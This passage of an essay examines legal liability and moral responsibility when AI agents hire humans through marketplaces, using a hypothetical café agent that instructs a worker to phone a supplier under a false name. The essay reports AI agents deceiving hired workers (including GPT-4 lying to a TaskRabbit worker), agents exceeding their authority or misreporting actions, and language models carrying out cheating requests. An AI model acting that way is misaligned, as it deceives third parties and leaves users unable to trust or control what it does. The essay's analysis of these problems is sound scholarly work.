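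Strict liability is reasonable in industries such as chemical manufacturing and waste disposal, which are Krook's examples. A chemical company can inspect its tanks, train its staff and buy insurance. It also profits from the risk, so the threat of a conviction encourages care. A worker paid $25 to collect a parcel can do very little to find out whether it is part of a fraud. The threat would mostly deter honest people from taking errands, though those who needed the money most would keep taking them. It would not deter the user who planned the fraud.

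The proposal would also treat workers more harshly than other people who help with crimes. The UK Supreme Court held that an accessory must intend to help with the prohibited act and know the facts that make it prohibited, even when the offence itself requires no guilty mind. If Hall had survived, strict liability could have made her guilty of the fraud that endangered her life.

When Krook discusses workers in detail, he argues for a milder rule, a duty to take reasonable care, and gives the example of a worker whom an agent asks to accept a huge transfer of money. British money-laundering law already covers much of this, because a person who handles the proceeds of crime can be guilty if they merely suspect where the money came from. A rule based on suspicion gives workers a reason to refuse strange requests without punishing those who noticed nothing strange, but prosecutors still have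 to prove what the worker thought.

Strict liability for users is easier to defend, since they choose the agent, give it money and benefit from the result. Krook compares users to the keepers of dangerous animals under the UK's Animals Act 1971. But that Act makes keepers pay compensation, so it is a weaker precedent for criminal convictions. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 would be a closer precedent, because it can make an owner guilty of a crime if a dog is dangerously out of control. Krook acknowledges that a user may have had no warning that an agent was dangerous. Convicting a user seems excessive the first time an agent unexpectedly does harm, but less so if the user keeps running an agent that has already hired someone to commit fraud.

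He also considers requiring a human to approve an agent's decisions, but objects that an agent may make hundreds of them. That objection is weaker if only hires need approval, as they already do on OpenTrain. Approval would also help prosecutors, because a user who had read and approved an instruction could hardly deny knowing about it.

Another proposal is to make it a crime to knowingly bypass an agent's safety measures. This could cover users who take deliberate steps to get a harmful result, but it would need an exception for safety researchers, who bypass them to find weaknesses. It would not apply to the café owner, who did not bypass any safety measures.

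Krook proposes holding developers strictly liable for serious risks to society as a whole, and also applying an idea from Australian law called systems intentionality. A court would infer a company's state of mind from its policies and systems, so it wouldn't need to find one employee who intended the harm. If a company released an agent without fixing it after tests had repeatedly shown it telling workers to lie, the release could be evidence of recklessness. This approach seems more promising than punishing workers, because a developer can test its product and change it. However, the main Australian precedent, *Productivity Partners* (2024), was a civil case, and Krook accepts that the idea would require changes to criminal law.

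The UK already has one offence that doesn't require prosecutors to find a guilty executive. Under this offence, in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if someone who performs services for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. A worker hired by the organisation's AI agent could count as someone who performs services for it. But the offence doesn't apply if the worker was innocent of fraud, and a single café is too small to be covered.

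Krook rejects punishing the AI itself. After a punishment, a user could start again with a new chat or account, while punishing the whole model would affect every other user. It is also unclear what would count as punishment for software, which can't go to prison.

### What worker B knew

B made the call personally, so B would be the main offender, and prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone else was guilty. B knew the name was false, which is more than Hall knew, but knowing that isn't enough to convict B.

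Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud if they dishonestly make a statement that they know is, or might be, untrue or misleading, and intend, by making it, to gain money or property or to cause someone else to lose it. To decide whether B was dishonest, a court would first establish what B believed, then apply the standards of ordinary decent people. If B thought the supplier had agreed to a test of its staff, giving the false name might not be dishonest. The prosecution would also have to prove that B intended a gain or loss of money or property. The price list probably wouldn't count, because English criminal law doesn't normally treat confidential information as property, so the prosecution might rely instead on B's $40 or the business that the supplier stood to lose.

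The price list is less of a problem under American law, because the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that confidential business information can be property for the purposes of federal fraud law. B could be guilty of wire fraud for lying to get the prices if the call crossed state lines and B intended to cheat the supplier out of them. B's best defence would again be a sincere belief that the supplier had agreed.

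Trade secret theft would be harder to prove. The federal crime requires an intention to use the secret for the benefit of someone other than its owner, and an intention to harm the owner or knowledge that the theft will do so. B may have had no idea who wanted the prices. (England has no general crime of trade secret theft, although it does punish some spying for foreign powers.)

Several warning signs would count against B. The most serious is the instruction to use a false name, because an ordinary customer can ask for a quotation in their own name. Another is the request for confidential prices, because people can get public information without a false name. It would be worse for B if the agent had told B to pose as someone from the rival café, refused to identify its customer, or told B to delete the messages. The $40 fee is weak evidence by itself. Mehta and Deshkumar found a median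 of only $10 for tasks that included checking facts by phone, but a patient caller might reasonably charge $40.

None of these signs proves what B knew, but together they could persuade a jury that B thought the call was probably a trick and chose not to ask. If messages showed that B asked whether the supplier had agreed and the agent said yes, that would be strong evidence against this conclusion.

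### What the café owner knew

When B made the call, the owner had asked only for an explanation of a rival's success. The owner didn't intend or know about a fraud, and failing to read the agent's messages was only careless. On those facts the owner isn't guilty of fraud, though a civil court might criticise the lack of supervision.

A few changes to the story would make a conviction much more likely. If the owner had seen the script and let the agent continue, a jury could find that the owner intended the call to happen. An owner who told the agent to get the supplier's prices "and don't tell me how" might be wilfully blind if they believed the agent would probably use deception. If the owner knew that the agent had paid someone to lie the week before, that would be evidence of intention, though a jury could still decide that the owner had only been foolish.

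The owner can also become guilty later. It is a federal crime to receive or possess a trade secret while knowing that someone obtained it without authorisation, if the person also has the intent required for trade secret theft. If the agent reports that a caller got the list by using a false name, and the owner then uses the list to take business from the supplier, the owner could be guilty, provided the list qualifies as a trade secret. But the owner can't become guilty of the phone call by learning about it afterwards, because the guilty mind has to exist at the time of the act. If B honestly believed the supplier had agreed to the call, and the owner deletes the list on discovering where it came from, neither has committed fraud, even though the supplier has been deceived.

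## When is the marketplace liable?

Worker A and worker B both found their jobs on a marketplace, which displayed the posts, carried the messages and held the money. The marketplace may also be the easiest party to find, since it has a website and a bank account, while the café owner may be known only by an account name. But in the United States, the marketplace has a defence that the owner lacks.

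### Section 230

A newspaper that prints a libellous letter can be liable as if it had written the letter. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, exempts websites from this rule by barring courts from treating a site as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling that exposed an online service to libel claims because it had removed some offensive posts, which made it safer for a service to remove nothing.

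A marketplace that ignores a warning about a job post may still be immune. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone had posted fake advertisements on AOL that listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number and offered T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL repeatedly. A federal appeals court held that he couldn't sue the company, partly because a site that became liable after every complaint would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about. Most courts have followed that decision.

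Section 230 doesn't block federal prosecutions, intellectual property claims or, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking. A marketplace that knowingly helped a customer commit fraud could therefore still face federal charges.

### Claims that get past Section 230

Claimants have also avoided Section 230 by arguing that their case isn't about publishing. The four best-known examples relevant to job posts all come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow them.

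Roommates.com made its users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and it used the answers to decide which listings to show them. In 2008 the court held that the site had helped to create this content. A site loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. The site kept its protection for an open comments box, although some users wrote discriminatory preferences there. (It eventually won the whole case, because the court decided in 2012 that housing discrimination law doesn't cover the choice of a flatmate.)

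*Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) is closer to hiring. Two men browsed profiles on Model Mayhem, a networking site for models, and contacted women while posing as talent scouts. They lured one woman to a fake audition in Florida, drugged her and raped her. She alleged that the site's owner already knew about the men and hadn't warned users. The court held that Section 230 didn't bar her claim, because the company could have posted a warning without removing or changing anything a user had written. It didn't decide whether the company had a duty to warn her, which can be harder to establish. Another woman sued the dating site Match.com after a man she had met there attacked her. Section 230 didn't bar her claim either, but it failed because the site had no special relationship with her that would create such a duty.

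In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two young men who died in a car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The car had reached 123 miles per hour, and many users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100. The court treated the suit as a claim about a dangerous product, because the parents' complaint didn't depend on what anyone posted.

To curb illegal holiday lets, Santa Monica banned websites from processing bookings for homes that weren't on the city's register. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the court upheld the ban because a site could comply by checking the register before it took a booking, without removing the advertisement.

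These rulings have limits. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a man alleged that the dating app had matched him, at 15, with adults who raped him. The Ninth Circuit rejected his design and warning claims, reasoning that they would have required Grindr to monitor or suppress users' communications. It distinguished *Internet Brands*, where the company had allegedly known about two particular men. A worker who argues only that marketplaces attract dangerous customers would probably lose for the same reason.

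### Does "another" include an AI agent?

Section 230 protects a site from liability only for information that another "person or entity" created or developed, at least in part. An AI agent isn't a person, so a claimant might argue that nobody provided its posts and the protection doesn't apply. A court would more likely treat the agent as its user's tool, as it would if the agent had made a contract, and attribute the posts to the user. Even if the court attributed them to the agent's developer instead, they would still have come from someone other than the marketplace.

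The marketplace's own contribution is a more serious problem. RentAHuman lets customers choose from several ready-made kinds of task or post anything, and it asks them to specify the task, the location and the proof they need. Most of this resembles the comments box on Roommates.com. One suggested task, "inspect a storefront", is fairly close to A's job, but inspecting a storefront is legal, and the agent added the yard and the hour. It would be different if the marketplace provided a template instructing workers to invent a reason for calling, because the marketplace would then be supplying the lie.

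The marketplace would have a much weaker defence if it used its own AI model to expand a customer's one-line goal into a full post. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated text, because generating text goes beyond choosing or arranging other people's content. His remark isn't binding, and the Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

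Courts disagree about whether sites are immune from claims over their recommendations. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit held that a site was immune because it had used neutral tools to deliver other people's content. The site had recommended a discussion group to a man who bought heroin through it and died. In 2024, the Third Circuit treated TikTok's recommendations as TikTok's own speech. RentAHuman lets a customer's agent "make the match", so a claim about the choice of worker would mostly concern the customer's software. A claim against RentAHuman would be easier to bring if the site ranked the applicants itself.

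### Responsibility for the people a platform sends out

Section 230 concerns information, so it is a weak defence against claims about what a worker did on the job. Uber has instead argued that its drivers are independent contractors, but that argument failed several times in 2026.

In February 2026 a federal jury ordered Uber to pay $8.5 million to Jaylynn Dean, who said that an Uber driver had raped her during a trip in Arizona in November 2023. The jury held Uber liable on the basis that the driver was its "apparent agent", according to *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million after being found liable* (Grantham-Philips and Golden, 2026). Apparent agency applies when a company leads customers to believe that someone works for it and they reasonably rely on that belief. The company's view that the driver is a contractor doesn't settle whether it is liable, according to Daily Journal's *Lyft sexual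 assault cases consolidated as Uber hit with $8.5M verdict*.

The same jury found that Uber had not been negligent and that its safety systems weren't defective. This is surprising because Uber's software had rated the trip's risk at 0.81 out of 1 and dispatched the driver without a warning, as JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* (2026) reports. The jury may have doubted that the score predicted much. The verdict means that a marketplace with good safety measures can still be liable if customers think they are dealing with its own staff.

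The verdict may be overturned. Courthouse News reported that Uber planned to appeal over the judge's instructions on apparent agency. In March, Uber asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that Arizona law doesn't allow this kind of liability, according to Law360's *Dean v. Uber Technologies Incorporated et al*.

In April a North Carolina jury found Uber liable after a driver grabbed a passenger's thigh, and awarded her $5,000. The judge, Charles Breyer, had already ruled that Uber was a "common carrier", a business that offers transport to the public and owes passengers special protection (McAvoy, 2026, *Uber hit with $5,000 jury verdict for driver’s creepy behavior*). The jury then had to decide only whether the attack had happened. Uber said it had strong grounds for appeal. Florida and Texas have exempted ride-hailing companies from the common carrier rule by statute, so the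 same conduct could have a different result there.

Uber also won a case in 2025, when a California jury found that it wasn't liable for an alleged assault. Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial* reports that another passenger settled just before opening statements in the third scheduled federal test trial. The federal litigation includes more than 3,000 lawsuits, so the results so far are a small sample, though lawyers chose these cases as tests for the rest.

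The largest award came from a private arbitrator. In 2023 an Uber driver stopped beside a California highway at night after a passenger vomited. The driver argued with her and drove away, and traffic killed the other passenger, Emily Normandin-Parker, who was 23. The arbitrator, Richard Stone, a retired judge, awarded her parents $40 million from Uber and the driver. Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver's negligence* (2026) reports that he rejected Uber's claim to be only a technology platform, although California lets the company treat its drivers as contractors. Sumagaysay (2026), in *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway*, reports that he also rejected its argument about contractors. An arbitrator's decision doesn't bind any court, but it shows that a worker can be a contractor for employment purposes while the company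 is still liable for the worker's negligence.

RentAHuman is less exposed to liability than Uber. Uber assigns the driver and sets the price, while RentAHuman's customers choose from the applicants and set the budget. The home page invites customers to "choose who represents you on the ground", which suggests that the worker represents the customer. The common carrier rule also wouldn't usually apply, because an errand isn't transport. Sign campaigns are a harder case. The site offers a planner with a map of pedestrian traffic, and a customer who buys a campaign that way might reasonably think that RentAHuman supplies the sign-holders.

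Apparent agency also depends on who relied on the brand. It could help a customer whose belongings a worker stole, but not the café owner's neighbours or the supplier, who had no idea that a marketplace was involved in B's call.

### What terms of service can change

Marketplaces use their terms of service to put these risks on customers and workers. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* makes the client responsible for defining the task and for selecting or approving the worker, even if the client uses a feature that speeds up the choice. That would presumably include a client who left the choice to software. The terms of Taskrabbit's delivery service say the company has no control over the quality, timing or legality of the work. Amazon's Mechanical Turk *Participation Agreement* made workers responsible for complying with all laws that applied to them, including those for independent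 contractors, which would cover their taxes.

RentAHuman's instructions also leave the customer to check both the worker and the work. JURIST's commentary warns that the site might escape responsibility for a criminal task if its terms disclaim whatever agents post.

A disclaimer of this kind protects the marketplace less than it seems to. The supplier never agreed to the marketplace's terms, so those terms can't take away the supplier's right to sue. A and B did agree, but the law limits which rights they can give up. In California, a contract can't excuse a business from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In England, a business can't use a contract term to avoid liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. When a company's terms describe an arrangement inaccurately, courts can look at how the arrangement works in practice, as the UK Supreme Court did with Uber's drivers.

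Terms can still decide where a dispute is heard. Normandin-Parker's case went to arbitration because Uber's riders agree to arbitration when they sign up. Her parents won, but the decision was private until their lawyers released it about two months later. For a worker with a $25 claim, arbitration may be cheaper than going to court, or starting it may cost more than the claim is worth. Someone who wins may still not be paid if the marketplace is a small company without insurance. Krook calls RentAHuman's operation and funding opaque, which makes it hard to judge whether the company could pay a large award.

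### The European rules

The EU's Digital Services Act also protects sites that host what others post, but only if they have no actual knowledge of illegal content and, when someone claims damages, aren't aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once a host knows, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access to it. A sufficiently precise complaint from anyone can give it that knowledge, a rule the American court rejected in *Zeran*. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything their users post.

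The exemption is for neutral hosts. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace loses the exemption for any offer it helps the seller optimise or promote. For claims under consumer law, the Digital Services Act also removes the exemption if the marketplace leads an average consumer to think that it provides the service itself or controls the person who does. This test is close to the American idea of apparent agency.

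Some platforms control a service so closely that they count as providing it, rather than as mere intermediaries. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled on a complaint by Barcelona taxi drivers that Uber was operating without taxi licences. It held that Uber's service was part of a transport service, because Uber had "decisive influence" over the conditions under which drivers worked. Uber set the maximum fare, collected it, had some control over the quality of cars and drivers, and could exclude drivers. The case was about licensing, but it also affects liability, because a company that provides the underlying service can't claim a hosting provider's exemption for that service. Two years later the court reached the opposite result for Airbnb, where the people renting out homes set their own prices.

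RentAHuman looks more like Airbnb, since the customer sets the price and the company doesn't tell workers how to do the job. If it sold standard errands at fixed prices and gave workers its own instructions, it would look more like Uber.

The Court of Justice's *Russmedia* ruling of December 2025 may affect marketplaces more. In 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace, falsely claiming that a woman offered sexual services and including her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other sites had already copied it. Removing it that quickly would normally have been enough to avoid liability under the ordinary hosting rules.

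The court held that Russmedia shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement, because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes and its terms let it reuse them. Under the GDPR, such an operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life or health, before it publishes them. It must then check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse to publish the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying. The operator can't avoid these duties by relying on the hosting exemption. The ruling interpreted an older law on hosting, but the result would probably be the same under the Digital Services Act, which also leaves the GDPR intact.

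### The posts that hired A and B

In the United States, A would probably lose against the marketplace. Section 230 blocks the claim that the marketplace should have rejected the post, because that claim treats it as a publisher. A would have a stronger claim for failure to warn if other workers had already reported that this account sent people onto private property at night. The marketplace would argue that, unlike the company in *Internet Brands*, it learned of the danger only from a customer's posts, and that it had no duty to A. The no-duty argument is weaker here than it was for Match.com, because A was working through the site and the site held A's pay, but no court seems to have decided whether those facts are enough to create a duty.

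A could also argue that the marketplace was defective because it let software hire a stranger without a person's approval. Requiring approval would not change the post's wording, and that point persuaded the court in *Lemmon*. But a court might see the claim as a challenge to the post's content, because this feature injures nobody until an agent sends a dangerous instruction, whereas Snapchat's filter was dangerous whatever the user posted. This seems to be A's best argument, though *Grindr* makes it risky.

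The supplier can point to a more obviously improper post, and might try Section 230's exception for intellectual property. But Congress specified in the Defend Trade Secrets Act that the Act isn't an intellectual property law for the purposes of other federal statutes, so Section 230 probably still protects the marketplace from a claim under it. That leaves the supplier with claims against B, who may have little money, and the café owner, if the marketplace can identify them.

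In Europe the result would depend on what the marketplace knew. If someone at the marketplace read the request to get confidential prices under a false name, they would have good reason to think it was illegal, and the marketplace would have to act. If nobody read it, the first complaint would probably come from the supplier, after B had made the call. The marketplace would learn less from A's post, because a request for photographs of a yard doesn't show that the owner objects.

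*Russmedia* wouldn't help either of them much, since neither post has to include anyone's personal data. It is more relevant to posts like the one on RentAHuman that asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco. If a similar post in Europe also described the person's health or sex life, the marketplace would have to check it before publishing it.

### Should a marketplace have to read every post?

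The best argument for immunity is that a marketplace earns little from each errand but could lose millions over one of them. If it were liable for every harmful post, it would have to read every post, reject anything doubtful, or close. Only large companies could afford the lawyers and reviewers. When Congress removed part of the immunity for sex trafficking in 2018, Craigslist closed its American personal ads within days, saying that it couldn't take the risk, although most of the ads had nothing to do with trafficking.

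Fear of liability can also shut out workers. The Iranian lawyer who wrote JURIST's commentary tried to register with RentAHuman and learned that its jobs weren't available in Iran. The lawyer argues that compliance software often blocks far more than sanctions law requires. A marketplace liable for injuries might exclude whole countries, or anyone without insurance.

But the example also shows that RentAHuman can screen people before they take a job when it thinks the legal risk is its own. Reading the posts would not have been very expensive either. Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 posts covered about two weeks, and one person spending five minutes on each could have read them all in just over 25 hours. At $30 an hour, each post would cost $2.50 to review, a tenth of the price of a $25 errand. Posts that pay $1 often have hundreds of places, so the cost per worker would be tiny. A site with a hundred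 thousand posts would need software to choose which ones a person reads, and that software would have to be harder to evade than the simple rules Mehta and Deshkumar tested.

Reading posts can also miss harmful plans, which is a bigger problem than its cost. A reviewer can't recognise a harmful plan from one errand that looks innocent, and the café owner's agent could leave the false name out of the post and send it to B in a private message. A rule that made marketplaces liable for everything they failed to catch would therefore punish some that had been careful. It might also push marketplaces to read all the messages between workers and customers, which would reduce their privacy.

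A narrower duty could avoid most of these problems. The law could require a marketplace to investigate when someone reports a customer, and to stop processing that customer's hires if the report is credible. *HomeAway* suggests that American lawmakers could regulate the hire and the payment in this way without conflicting with Section 230, as long as the post itself could stay online. The duty to investigate would need careful drafting, because courts might see it as a duty to monitor content. Mehta and Deshkumar also propose warnings on risky categories of job, and a lock on escrow so that a customer can't close a task without paying or formally rejecting the worker. A warning about entering private property at night might have made A ask whether the yard's owner had agreed. The duty to investigate would not have helped A if the café owner's account was too new to have been reported.

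## Who is morally responsible?

Moral blame can differ from legal liability. A marketplace that no court can hold liable may still deserve blame for ignoring reports about a dangerous customer, and a careful employer may have to pay for an accident that nobody could have prevented. Some philosophers argue that when an AI causes harm, nobody may have had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame. Victims may then struggle to get compensation, an apology or even an explanation, as Da Silva (2024) points out in *Responsibility Gaps*.

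### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that the operator of an ordinary machine takes over control from the manufacturer and becomes responsible for what happens, because the manual describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Machines that learn don't fit this scheme, because they change their own rules while in use. In one example, an office lift that adapts to traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings.

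In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, such as deliberately bombing soldiers who were trying to surrender. The designers built the weapon to make its own decisions, the commander could not control those decisions, and punishing a machine seems meaningless. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, since someone must be able to answer for killing in war.

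Together, the two papers support this argument:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A learning machine can cause harm that neither its maker nor its user could foresee or control.
3. The machine itself can't be morally responsible.
4. Therefore, when a machine causes such harm, nobody is morally responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to accept this gap or give up the machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic. The language model inside an AI agent usually doesn't learn while it works, but the agent's goals are so open-ended that a similar problem arises. The café owner could not have predicted the script for worker B's phone call any more than the manufacturer could have predicted the delay on the 34th floor.

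### Is choosing to use the agent enough?

The most direct reply, described in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), is that people are responsible for a system they don't understand or control because they chose to deploy it. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, where he says that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. He rightly calls that a different point, because taking a bad risk is different from causing a particular harm, but it does mean that someone is to blame for taking the risk.

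This reply works only if the risk was unreasonable. A user who tests an agent, limits its spending and checks its hires may have done everything anyone could fairly ask. If the agent still harms someone, the responsibility gap reappears, although such cases should be less common than Matthias's argument implies.

How much users can foresee also depends on their experience. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent departing from what its user expected, for example by exceeding its authority or misreporting its actions. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice. Most of the posts came from people interested in programming, and the survey measured users' opinions about noticing failures, not whether they actually miss them.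 Still, the findings suggest that an experienced user should expect an agent to overstep sometimes and shouldn't count on catching it. The user is therefore more to blame for giving the agent a payment card without limits than for missing one bad message.

Another reply is that people can accept responsibility in advance. The philosopher John Danaher calls this "responsibilisation", which means openly facing a difficult choice and accepting the consequences. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* extends the idea to doctors who can't tell whether an opaque system is right. A café owner could similarly promise to put right any harm the agent causes. That promise would create a duty to explain, apologise and pay, but it wouldn't make the owner blameworthy, just as paying for a window their child broke doesn't make parents to blame for breaking it.

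Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome because it spares people the burden of choosing when every option is terrible. That argument has little to do with the café owner, who didn't face a tragic choice and could have done without the price list.

### No gap, or too many people to ask?

Several philosophers deny that the responsibility gap exists or that it matters much. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists Johannes Himmelreich, Peter Königs and Daniel Tigard among them. Himmelreich argues that commanders can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does even if they don't control each act. Königs asks those who believe in the gap to explain exactly when it occurs and why anyone should worry about it. Tigard holds that responsibility takes several forms, and his *Technological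 Answerability and the Severance Problem* examines how demanding answers can keep people connected to what their technology does.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, point out that humans often have a poor understanding of their own behaviour and limited control over it, yet people still hold one another responsible. So imperfect knowledge and control can't be enough to create a responsibility gap. This is a good objection to a strict reading of the first premise, but it doesn't settle how much control responsibility requires, and the café owner had less control over B's script than most people have over their own words.

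Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, would replace the idea of a responsibility gap with that of "control gaps", where someone has less control than there ought to be. On this view, the café owner's problem began when an agent gained the power to hire strangers without anyone checking, before it had harmed anyone.

The most developed reply is that there are too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the family an explanation, even if all he can say is that he took care and still failed. Kiener holds that people must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, whether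 or not they were at fault.

Kiener applies this rule to a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither flaw would have caused a crash alone, but together they do, and both Carol and Dan must answer for it. Each person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others share it. Someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, but even a small contributor has that duty.

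Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers don't recognise this kind of responsibility, and that having so many responsible people creates practical problems. It also doesn't identify someone to punish, which is what Sparrow was looking for. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) notes that people in this debate use "responsibility" in different senses. Kiener and Sparrow can therefore both be right, because several people may owe the victim an explanation even if nobody deserves punishment for the harm.

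### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. Krook, citing a 2025 article by Constantinescu and Kaptein, argues that the same problem can arise with AI agents. An agent's behaviour may depend on the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the text the model generates, and messages from tools or other agents.

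Thompson returned to the problem in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) and suggested describing the harm more precisely. Perhaps no individual caused all the damage from an oil spill, but someone may have skipped a safety check. Likewise, it may be hard to say who caused the supplier's loss, but much easier to find out who let the agent hire people without approval.

He also limits the excuse of ignorance. Some kinds of failure are so common that any competent manager should prepare for them, even without knowing which employee will break which rule. GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment, and since then developers have known that a model may lie to someone it has hired. A developer in 2026 could therefore hardly claim that a false name on the phone was unforeseeable.

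Even after everyone has accepted their share of responsibility, the harm may be much larger than any of their mistakes. Thompson therefore recommends appointing particular people to watch for weaknesses in an organisation and correct them, so that it is clear who failed if the same harm happens again. That could work well at Andon Labs. It is harder to arrange in the café case, because the owner, the developer, the marketplace and B don't belong to one organisation and nobody is in charge of all of them.

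A single company can also lose track of who is responsible. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) examines companies where AI agents write software and people formally approve it. As with human reviews of dismissals, approval can become a formality when people have too little time, and the paper argues that more automation makes this worse. It recommends making someone responsible for whole batches or systems instead of individual decisions. An owner who taps "approve" on 30 hires while serving customers would also have too little time to review them properly.

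### Could the agent itself be responsible?

The third premise can also be disputed. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* explains that many philosophers think a group can be responsible in its own right, because each member's contribution may be small even when what the group did is appalling. The philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with companies and other organised groups, and argues that an AI system might also qualify if it could understand moral reasons and act on them. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if developers built them to work as moral agents or someone had arranged to take on the liability.

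The comparison is weakest on consequences. A fine costs a company money, and its managers and shareholders have reason to prevent another one. Thompson sees a difficulty in this, because punishing an organisation always affects individuals, some of whom may be innocent. But the effect on individuals is also why the punishment works. If a court somehow fined the café's agent, the money would come from the owner. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the related objection that no one, including the machine, would be an appropriate target for punishment.

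*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends the more limited claim that an AI system can be blameworthy in an everyday sense, because its conduct, like a person's, can reveal indifference to others. The café agent's script may have revealed indifference to honesty. But blaming the agent wouldn't get the supplier an apology worth having, and the owner or the developer would still have to change the agent's behaviour.

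Blaming machines may also lead people to excuse humans. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) presented Sparrow's bombing scenario to people in the United States, Japan and Germany, who were quite willing to hold the weapon responsible and partly excused the humans who worked with it. In two studies with 3,559 participants, *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found that people wanted to punish automated systems, although they didn't believe punishment would deter anyone or give victims real retribution. There seems to be little direct evidence of how observers would divide blame among an agent, its user and a paid worker. If the same pattern holds, the café owner might benefit from saying "the AI did it" even where a court would reject that defence.

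### Do people behave worse when they delegate?

A vague goal can be innocent, but it can also be a way to get something dishonest done without asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this in 13 experiments. In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so lying paid. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Other participants had to give the job to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

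| How the participant instructed the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did gave very similar results.

The figure for the dial calls for some caution because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But people who wrote rules had far more ways to cheat, and most didn't cheat, so the number of settings can't fully explain the result. Not having to ask explicitly for a lie probably made cheating easier.

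The results were less worrying when people gave written instructions, which is how users normally direct AI agents. When 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between human and machine agents. In a later experiment on tax evasion, the difference was small. On average, people wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans 85.0%.

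The agents themselves differed much more. The humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they would earn more by following instructions. The language models carried out about 60% to 95%. The study used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current models may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, while a general reminder about honesty reduced it much less.

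*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, so delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. The same paper describes an older experiment in which people delegated selfish choices to other humans, picking representatives who would donate the least on their behalf.

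In the café case, an AI wrote the dishonest instruction and a human carried it out, which partly reverses the roles in the experiments. The experiments give some reason to hope that a human worker would refuse when a machine wouldn't. But an agent with a hundred applicants can ask someone else. Köbis and colleagues also found that people who chose an agent by its record preferred dishonest agents. An AI agent that rehires whoever gets results could end up favouring workers who don't object.

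### Do people obey a machine?

Machines seem to have some authority over people, though perhaps less than humans do. In a 2013 experiment at the University of Manitoba, Cormier and colleagues asked 27 people to rename computer files by hand, a deliberately tedious task. When people wanted to stop, either a human or a small robot urged them to continue. With the human, 86% stayed for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with the robot. The study was small and the task was harmless, so it doesn't show that people would lie or trespass for a machine.

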